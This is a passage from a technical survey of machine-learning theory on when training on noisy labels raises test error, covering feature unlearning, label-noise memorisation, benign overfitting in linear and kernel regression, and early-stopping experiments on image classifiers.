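R is the alignment between a neuron and the target direction. S measures how well a neuron's output matches the target, and T how much two neurons' outputs overlap. The alignment and the second-layer weight then obey

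dR/dτ = ½ a (1 − R²) (2S′(R) − a T′(R))

da/dτ = S(R) − a T(R)

with R = 0 and a = ā at the start. Up to the unit of time, these are the equations of the first stage in Montanari and Urbani's theory, extended to a target that can differ from the activation. They contain no label noise. Each variable moves down the slope of the test loss, so the test error can never rise.

Training has a fast part and a slow part. The alignment R grows quickly while a hardly changes, until R reaches the curve on which dR/dτ = 0:

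a = 2S′(R)/T′(R)

Imai and colleagues call this curve the critical manifold. The network then drifts slowly along it. If it drifts towards larger R, it keeps its features. If it drifts towards R = 0, where the curve goes to infinity, a grows without limit and the features disappear.

A small example shows how losing features can reduce the error. Take the activation ψ(z) = z + (z² − 1) and the target φ(z) = z − (z² − 1). In a very wide network with alignment R, the output is aR·z + aR²·(z² − 1), where z is the input's projection onto the target direction. The linear part has the right sign and the quadratic part has the wrong one. The network does best if aR is close to 1 and aR² is close to zero, which requires a large a and a small R. Solving the equations from ā = 1 gives these values:

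| Time τ | Second-layer weight a | Alignment R | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 2.79 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.16 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.11 | 2.45 |
| 430 | 10 | 0.07 | 2.29 |
| Limit | infinite | 0 | 2.00 |

The alignment peaks early and then decays, while the error keeps falling towards 2, the variance of the target's quadratic part. The best linear model has the same error, and a lazy network would also reach it. The network could reproduce the target exactly with a = −1 and R = −1, but when a starts positive, training moves away from that solution.

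Imai and colleagues give general conditions for this outcome. Let k₁ be the degree of the lowest nonlinear term in the activation, and k₀ the degree of the lowest nonlinear term that the activation and the target share. If b₁c₁ > 0, the network loses its features when ā lies in a suitable range and one of two conditions holds:

- k₀ + 1 > 2k₁, which happens when the activation has a low-order nonlinear term that the target lacks
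- k₀ + 1 < 2k₁ and b_k c_k is negative at k = k₀, so the shared term has opposite signs, as in the example

Neither condition holds in Montanari and Urbani's main example, where the activation and the target are the same function. With fresh batches, that network would keep its alignment. It loses its features only because it trains repeatedly on the same samples and fits their noise.

The suitable range consists of large values of ā. For small R the critical manifold is close to a = b₁/(c₁R), so a network with a large ā reaches it at a small R, where the drift is towards zero. According to the abstract, the initial scale of the second layer mitigates unlearning. In the theorem a smaller scale helps, contrary to the statement in the previous section that a larger one does.

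The boundary can be sharp, as one of Imai and colleagues' simulated settings shows. All five activation coefficients equal 1, as do the target's, except for its quadratic coefficient, which is −1. The equations predict a boundary at about ā = 9.3, and the simulations started from ā = 5, 9 and 10. From ā = 5, the alignment jumps to about 0.7 and then approaches 1. From ā = 9, it settles near 0.1, rises slowly for a long time and then jumps, so the loss falls in steps. From ā = 10, it settles near 0.09 and decays to zero.

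The theorem also gives the speed of the loss. When the shared term has opposite signs,

R ~ τ^(−1/(k₀+1)) and a ~ τ^(1/(k₀+1))

and the product aR tends to b₁/c₁. In the worked example k₀ = 2, so a grows roughly as the cube root of 6τ. Under the first condition, 2k₁ replaces k₀ + 1. In numerical solutions, the slopes approached the theoretical values of 1/3 and 1/4.

The proof assumes that the alignment changes infinitely fast compared with a. Imai and colleagues support this assumption with numerical solutions and an argument for small R, but do not derive it for the whole path. They also trained networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons on fresh batches of 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions. The alignment decayed and the second-layer weights grew, as in the theory. But 10,000 steps correspond to only τ = 20 for the smaller network and τ = 10 for the larger, so the experiments show only the beginning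 of the decay.

Feature unlearning and rising test error can therefore each occur without the other. With fresh batches, a network can lose its features while its test error falls. In linear regression, the test error rises although the model has no learned features to lose. The two occur together in Montanari and Urbani's network because the growth of the second layer causes both.

### Classification with wrong labels

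In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) study classification with some wrong labels and follow the correctly and wrongly labelled samples separately. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One is yμ, where y is the true class, +1 or −1, and μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is random noise ξ, independent of the class, with variance σ_ξ² per coordinate. A constant fraction of the training labels, below one half, is wrong. The model is a two-layer convolutional network of rectifiers that applies each neuron to both patches. Gradient descent trains its first layer on the logistic loss.

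Each neuron's weight vector is the sum of its starting value, a multiple of μ, and a multiple of each training sample's noise patch ξ_i. The coefficient of μ, called the signal coefficient, measures how much the neuron has learned about the classes. The coefficient of each ξ_i, called a noise coefficient, measures how far the neuron has memorised sample i.

All samples contribute to the signal coefficient. Correctly labelled samples push it up and mislabelled ones push it down, but the correct ones are in the majority. A noise coefficient receives a push from its own sample only. The ratio between the two speeds is therefore of order

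n · ‖μ‖² / (σ_ξ² d)

Han and colleagues assume that this ratio is of constant order. They also need d to be much larger than n², so that the noise patches are nearly perpendicular and the network can memorise each sample separately.

They prove that training has two stages. By a time T₁ of order nm/(ησ_ξ²d) steps, where η is the step size, every signal coefficient exceeds every noise coefficient. The network then assigns all training samples to their true classes, so it fits all the correct labels but not the wrong ones. If training stops at T₁, the network misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−d/(C′n)) of new inputs, where C′ is a constant.

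Fitted samples have small gradients under the logistic loss, so the mislabelled samples dominate later training and their noise coefficients keep growing. By the time the training loss is close to zero, these coefficients outweigh the signal for a constant fraction of all samples, and the network fits those samples' wrong labels. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' mislabelling rates. The signal coefficients stay positive throughout, so the network retains the signal direction while its test error rises. Without wrong labels, the network fits every sample and its test error stays small.

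The separation at T₁ also helps to find the wrong labels, because at that time every correctly labelled sample has a loss of at most ln 2 and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least ln 2. Practitioners already use this idea when they keep only the samples with a small loss.

The researchers checked the theorem with 100 samples, d = 2,000, a signal of length 20 and 10% wrong labels. The signal coefficient grew first, and the noise coefficients of the mislabelled samples later overtook it. Accuracy on the mislabelled samples, measured against their wrong labels, fell to zero and then rose. In a deeper network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% wrong labels, this accuracy also dropped and then climbed to 100%. Throughout training, the network's test accuracy stayed below that of the same network trained on correct labels. The wrong labels therefore did harm, but this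 comparison does not show how much of it came late in training.

The order of learning is the same in regression. For a linear model with squared loss on these inputs, the shared signal gives one mode with eigenvalue ‖μ‖² + σ_ξ²d/n, and the samples' noise patches give the other n − 1 modes an eigenvalue of about σ_ξ²d/n. These values are 420 and 20 in the researchers' synthetic experiment, so the model would learn the signal 21 times faster than it fits most of the label noise.

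The theorem explains why a network fits wrong labels last, but its lower bound on the final error depends on the test inputs resembling individual training samples. In Han and colleagues' test distribution, each input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training sample, plus fresh noise. They use this to imitate spurious features, such as backgrounds that recur in training and test photographs. A network that has memorised a wrong label for one patch repeats the mistake when that patch appears at test time. In the linear model, fitted label noise would add about σ² to the test error with recurring patches, but only about σ²n/d, or 5% of σ² in this example, if all the noise were fresh.

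### What sets the delay

The models differ in the quantity that grows slowly and in the effect of its growth.

| Model | What grows slowly | Samples reused | Test error rises | Learned direction lost | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Urbani, small initial second layer | Second-layer weights, up to order √m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Learning at order 1, overfitting at order m |
| Martin and colleagues, quadratic network | No separate slow quantity | Yes | Yes, more with label noise | Not studied | The same for learning and overfitting |
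| Imai and colleagues, fresh batches | Second-layer weights, without limit | No | No | Yes, under the stated conditions | Fast rise of R, then decay as a power of τ |
| Han and colleagues, wrong labels | Noise coefficients of mislabelled samples | Yes | Yes, on test inputs with recurring noise | No | Learning by T₁, overfitting later, by a factor that does not grow with m |

Only the first model has a delay that lengthens as the network and its dataset grow. In the classification model, increasing the width m slows the growth of the signal and noise coefficients by the same factor, so the ratio of their growth rates depends on n and the signal strength but not on m.

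These differences affect the choice of when to stop. A quadratic network lacks the long plateau that lets Montanari and Urbani's wide networks stop late with little increase in test error. Stopping far from the minimum is therefore likely to increase test error more, and the increase grows with n up to the peak. With fresh batches, held-out error never gives a reason to stop, even while the first layer loses its alignment. Someone who wants to reuse the first-layer features for another task would have to measure the alignment directly or test the features on that task during training.

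## When the test error does not rise

With noisy labels and isotropic inputs, the test error of linear regression always rises eventually, as the mode formulas showed. The rise can be very small or absent if the model can fit the noise along a huge number of weak directions.

### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when a linear model can fit every noisy label exactly and still predict almost as well as the true coefficients. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The paper studies the interpolating model with the shortest weight vector, which gradient flow reaches when it starts from zero weights.

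Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along the population's eigenvectors. Two quantities measure how many directions effectively remain after the k strongest:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i²

If D weak directions remain and all have the same variance, both quantities equal D. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is well below n, the excess test error due to label noise is, up to constant factors,

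σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients. The second is the error from the noise that the model fits in the weak directions. It is small when R_{k*} is much larger than n, because each weak direction then receives only a little of the noise and new inputs hardly vary along it. If k* is comparable to n or larger, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ². For the model to learn the signal as well, the total variance of the inputs must be small compared with nλ₁.

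As in the problem that Wu and colleagues constructed, weak directions also act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones. At convergence the weights are

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where XXᵀ contains the inner products between training inputs. If there are far more weak directions than samples, the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length close to V, the total variance of the weak directions. They therefore add approximately V times the identity matrix to XXᵀ. The weights on the strong directions become

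w_strong ≈ X_strongᵀ (X_strong X_strongᵀ + V·I)⁻¹ y

This is the ridge solution with penalty κ = V/n, although the training loss contains no penalty.

An explicit penalty adds to the built-in one. The error bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, depend on nκ + V. The best explicit penalty is therefore roughly the total penalty the problem needs minus V/n. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that the best explicit penalty can be zero or negative. Tsigler and Bartlett find that a negative penalty can help when a few strong directions are followed by a long plateau of weak ones and the signal is strong compared with the noise.

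The drawback of the built-in penalty is that it shrinks the strong coefficients and that the model learns almost nothing about any signal in the weak directions, as *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) notes.

### A good final error need not be the best one

Suppose n = 1,000 and σ² = 1. Ten input directions have variance 1 and true coefficients of variance 1. Another 100,000 directions have variance 0.001 each and carry no signal. Then V = 100, and the built-in penalty is κ = 0.1.

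At convergence, the model fits all 1,000 noisy labels exactly, but this overfitting is benign by any ordinary standard because excess test error is only about 0.10, compared with 10 before training. About 0.08 of the excess error comes from shrinking the strong coefficients by 9%. Fitting the noise adds about 0.01 in the strong directions and about 0.01 in the weak ones.

Stopping early still gives a lower error. The ten strong modes learn at speed 1.1 and the rest at about 0.1. By t = 7.5 the model has learned nearly all the signal it will ever learn, but it has fit only about half of the noise in the weak modes. The excess test error reaches its minimum of about 0.095 around this time and ends about 7% above it. If we divide the same weak variance V among more and more directions, the noise error in them, σ²n/D, goes to zero, and so does the late rise.

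A final model that predicts well may therefore still be worse than one from earlier in training. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) make the same point about ridge regression in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, where a positive penalty can improve on an interpolating model that already predicts well.

### How common benign overfitting is

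For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, benign overfitting is rare. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the variances fall as i^(−a) times a power of ln i, overfitting is benign only if a = 1 and the logarithmic factor keeps the total variance finite. Overfitting is therefore not benign for the power-law spectra with a > 1 from the earlier sections. Their r_k is proportional to k, so k* is proportional to n and the interpolating model has a noise error of order σ².

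If the dimension is finite but grows faster than n, many more spectra qualify. The variances can even fall exponentially if every direction also has a small extra variance. The sum of these extra variances must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

These theorems assume that the average label is a linear function of the inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption the shortest interpolating weight vector generally does not approach the best linear predictor, so overfitting is generally not benign. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover the kernels of very wide neural networks, because their features are not linear combinations of independent variables.

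### Random labels and a fixed kernel

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová ask the stricter question of when test error over the whole training path is lowest at interpolation. They answer it for kernel regression on the rules-and-facts model of Farné and colleagues. Each input x is a random vector of length √d. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of w*·x, where w* is a fixed unknown vector. Otherwise, its label is +1 or −1 at random. The random labels stay fixed throughout training, and the learner cannot tell which labels are random. The test error is the fraction of new inputs for which the predicted label differs from the rule's label.

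The kernel depends only on q = x·x'/d, the normalised inner product of two inputs, and we write it h(q). Infinitely wide random-features networks have kernels of this kind. Two numbers describe the kernel:

μ₁² = h′(0) and μ⋆² = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)

The first is the strength of its linear part, and the second adds up all its higher-order parts.

In the proportional limit, only these two numbers matter. Two different training inputs are almost perpendicular, with q of order 1/√d, so h(q) is close to h(0) + μ₁²q. But each input has q = 1 with itself, where the kernel equals h(0) + μ₁² + μ⋆². The kernel matrix of the training set is therefore approximately

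K ≈ (constant part) + μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ⋆² I

The constant part does not affect the errors in the limit. The last term appears only on the diagonal, so the higher-order part of the kernel lets the model adjust its output at each training input separately, with almost no effect on its output at other inputs.

A new input is almost perpendicular to every training input, so only the linear part of the kernel contributes to its prediction. At convergence this prediction is w·x, where

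w = Xᵀ (XXᵀ + d(μ⋆²/μ₁²)·I)⁻¹ y

This is linear ridge regression with penalty

κ = (d/n) · μ⋆²/μ₁²

The same model fits every training label exactly. Its higher-order part therefore acts like the weak directions in linear regression. The quadratic functions of d inputs alone supply about d²/2 directions, far more than n, so the noise the model fits in them adds nothing to the test error in the limit.

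### The boundary

The penalty κ is helpful only if it is large enough. To find the size that the problem needs, let z be w*·x scaled to unit variance. The average of y·z is

ω = (1 − ε)√(2/π)

because the average of |z| is √(2/π) and the random labels contribute nothing. A label is therefore ωz plus a remainder of variance 1 − ω² that is uncorrelated with z. For a linear predictor, the remainder acts like label noise. It includes both the random labels and the part of the sign function that no linear function can reproduce.

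The best ridge penalty in the earlier comparison with early stopping was κ* = σ²/(n·s²). Here σ² = 1 − ω² and s² = ω²/d, so

κ* = (d/n) · (1 − ω²)/ω²

The built-in penalty equals κ* when μ₁ = c(ε)·μ⋆, with

c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

For ε = 0.1, π/(2 · 0.81) is 1.939, so c is 0.939^(−1/2), or about 1.03. The value of c approaches 1.32 as ε goes to zero, and falls to 0.83 at ε = 0.2 and 0.44 at ε = 0.5. With noisier labels, the kernel therefore needs a relatively stronger higher-order part. The boundary does not depend on n/d, because both penalties are proportional to d/n.

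During training, predictions on new inputs follow the same path as they would under gradient descent on the linear ridge loss with penalty κ. For squared error and zero initial weights, the earlier results on penalised training therefore imply that the test error falls throughout training if κ ≥ κ* and eventually rises if κ < κ*.

Classification error needs a separate argument, because it equals the angle between w and w* divided by π. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compare how much each mode adds to the alignment with w* and how much it adds to the variance of the predictions. If κ ≥ κ*, the slow modes add the least variance per unit of alignment, so the angle keeps shrinking. If κ < κ*, they add the most, and late training widens the angle. Random initial coefficients don't change this boundary, because their influence decays too fast to reverse the late trend.

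This gives three regimes:

- If μ₁ > c(ε)μ⋆, the linear part dominates. The test error falls, reaches a minimum at a finite time and eventually rises.
- If μ₁ < c(ε)μ⋆, the higher-order part dominates. The test error falls until interpolation, but the built-in penalty is too strong, so the final error is higher than another kernel could achieve.
- If μ₁ = c(ε)μ⋆, the test error falls until interpolation and ends at the lowest value that any kernel in the family reaches at any training time.

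The formulas give the following values for ε = 0.1 and n/d = 1.5. The Gaussian kernel is h(q) = e^(−δ(1−q)), and a larger δ makes it narrower.

| Kernel | μ₁/μ⋆ | When the test error is lowest | Classification error at interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, error-function activation | 3.25 | Before interpolation | 27.0% |
| Random features, rectifier | 1.66 | Before interpolation | 25.1% |
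| Gaussian, δ = 1.205 | 1.03 | At interpolation | 24.6% |
| Gaussian, δ = 4 | 0.28 | At interpolation | 26.3% |

The last row shows that a model can be poor even if its test error never rises. The narrow Gaussian kernel has no higher test error when trained to interpolation than when stopped early, yet it ends with a higher error than the rectifier kernel, which overtrains. Since c(ε) is never above 1.32, both random-features kernels in the table overtrain at every level of label noise.

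### How much stopping gains

Early stopping helps only slightly in much of the first regime. No kernel can get below 24.6% error at any time in the tabulated setting, so stopping can lower the error of the rectifier kernel by at most 0.5 percentage points and that of the error-function kernel by at most 2.4. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot the gain for a kernel with μ₁/μ⋆ = 0.73 over a range of n/d and ε. There is no gain if less than about 26% of the labels are random. Above that fraction, the contours mark gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The ratio n/d changes the size of the gain but not the fraction of random labels at which it begins.

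Ridge regression does better than early stopping in this regime. If the built-in penalty is too small, an explicit penalty can make up the difference exactly, so that the model learns the same fraction of each mode as it would with the best kernel. Farné and colleagues derived this penalty, which reduces the error of both random-features kernels in the table to 24.6%. Early stopping multiplies the fraction learned in each mode by a factor that depends on the mode's speed, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that these fractions do not have the right proportions at any finite time. Early stopping does worse than tuned ridge in linear regression for the same reason. The tuned ridge model reaches the lowest test error with a positive training error, so it does not interpolate the training data.

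If the built-in penalty is too large, the best non-negative explicit penalty is zero. By the same algebra, a negative penalty would cancel the excess, but Farné and colleagues consider only positive penalties to keep the training problem convex. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports that zero or negative penalties can also be best for certain two-layer networks.

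### How far the kernel result extends

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked the formulas by simulating the full Gaussian kernel on synthetic data with up to 4,000 input dimensions, and the simulated errors matched the calculated curves. In some runs with large initial coefficients, the model kept improving on new inputs long after it had fit the random labels.

The boundary also holds for inputs with unequal variances, as long as the variances are bounded and the target direction is random with respect to them. It can move if the target lies mainly in the high-variance directions.

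The loss function matters too. Farné and colleagues also analysed the hinge loss, which penalises only predictions that are wrong or not confident enough. With this loss, a suitable kernel with a ridge penalty reaches a slightly lower error than any kernel that fits all the random labels.

Finally, the best kernel in this family is not optimal. At ε = 0.1 and n/d = 2.2, the lowest error with squared loss is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the optimal predictor for this model. The gap matters more with more data, because the kernel's error falls as (n/d)^(−1/2) and the optimal error as (n/d)^(−1).

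### Random labels in image classifiers

The kernel theory grew out of an experiment on neural networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a training set of 7,000 CIFAR10 photographs: 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles. They labelled the cats +1 and the dogs −1, and gave each automobile a fixed random label. Test error was the classification error on 2,000 new cats and dogs. To detect when the network had memorised the random labels, they also tracked the fraction of training automobiles whose label it got wrong.

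They compared a convolutional network with fixed random features, a two-layer convolutional network, and four deeper networks, each in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image. The trained networks minimised squared error for 1,500 passes over the data, without weight decay or changes to the images. The results are averages over about 30 random starting points.

As in earlier sections, the test error of the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks fell, then rose as they memorised the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted the labels of all the randomly labelled automobiles, and afterwards it hardly changed. The largest random-features network in Advani and Saxe also gained little from stopping early when the labels were clean. In this experiment a fifth of the labels were random, so a lack of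 noise cannot explain why the test error did not rise.

The pattern survived many changes to the experiment:

- **Training recipe.** Five architectures with about 2.7 million weights each, trained with cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images and a decaying step size, memorised every random label. Their test error then stayed near its lowest value for the rest of the run, up to 2,000 passes.
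- **Optimiser.** Large deep networks had a smaller gap between final and lowest test error than two-layer ones under several optimisers, step sizes and batch sizes.
- **Amount of data and noise.** A ResNet reached a stable plateau with 1,536 to 9,216 training images and with up to 80% random labels. The level of the plateau varied a great deal.
- **Which images have random labels.** When cats and dogs replaced the automobiles, the larger deep networks trained with squared error still did best after memorising the labels, though some had a visible rise afterwards.

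These experiments cannot rule out a small benefit from early stopping, because a gain of 0.3 percentage points, typical of the kernel example, amounts to only six of the 2,000 test images. They do show that the large deep networks avoid the clear late rise in test error seen in the shallow ones.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) tests a stopping rule on a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, some with wrong labels. The rule uses a score that is zero for both completely uncertain and completely confident predictions, and stops training when the average score peaks. With up to 40% wrong labels, the peak came before the network memorised them, and the rule worked about as well as established ones. With 60% or more, the peak came during memorisation, and the rule lost substantially more test accuracy.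 This fits the usual picture, in which the best stopping time comes before memorisation. The result may not carry over to other architectures.

### Classification error and squared error

A network has memorised a random label when its output has the right sign, but it interpolates the label only when its output equals +1 or −1 exactly. In the image experiment, the networks had memorised every random label, but their training squared error was still positive after 1,500 passes, and mostly still falling. They had therefore not reached the end point that the kernel theory describes.

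A network's outputs on new images can also become noisier without changing sign, which raises its squared test error but not its classification error. In the kernel model with zero initial weights, either both errors rise at some point or neither does. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured only the classification error on new images. Under cross-entropy, the difference between test loss and classification error can be extreme, as in the logistic regression problems discussed earlier.

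### What the theory leaves unexplained

In the kernel model, the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ is fixed before training. A deep network changes its features as it learns, and no one has shown that it reaches a ratio close to the critical one. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say only that the network's path resembles that of the critical kernel, and they leave open whether depth, width, architecture or feature learning is responsible.

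The resemblance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test error never rises for any kernel with μ₁ ≤ c(ε)μ⋆. If a deep network's test error does not rise, its built-in penalty could therefore be too strong or exactly right.

For networks that do learn features, the theory so far predicts that fitting noisy labels eventually raises the test error. Montanari and Urbani find this in two-layer networks, and Han and colleagues find it in convolutional networks. Both analyses cover shallow networks, as do the image experiments in which the error rose. No one has yet solved a model that learns its features from noisy labels, fits those labels exactly and has its lowest test error at the end of training.
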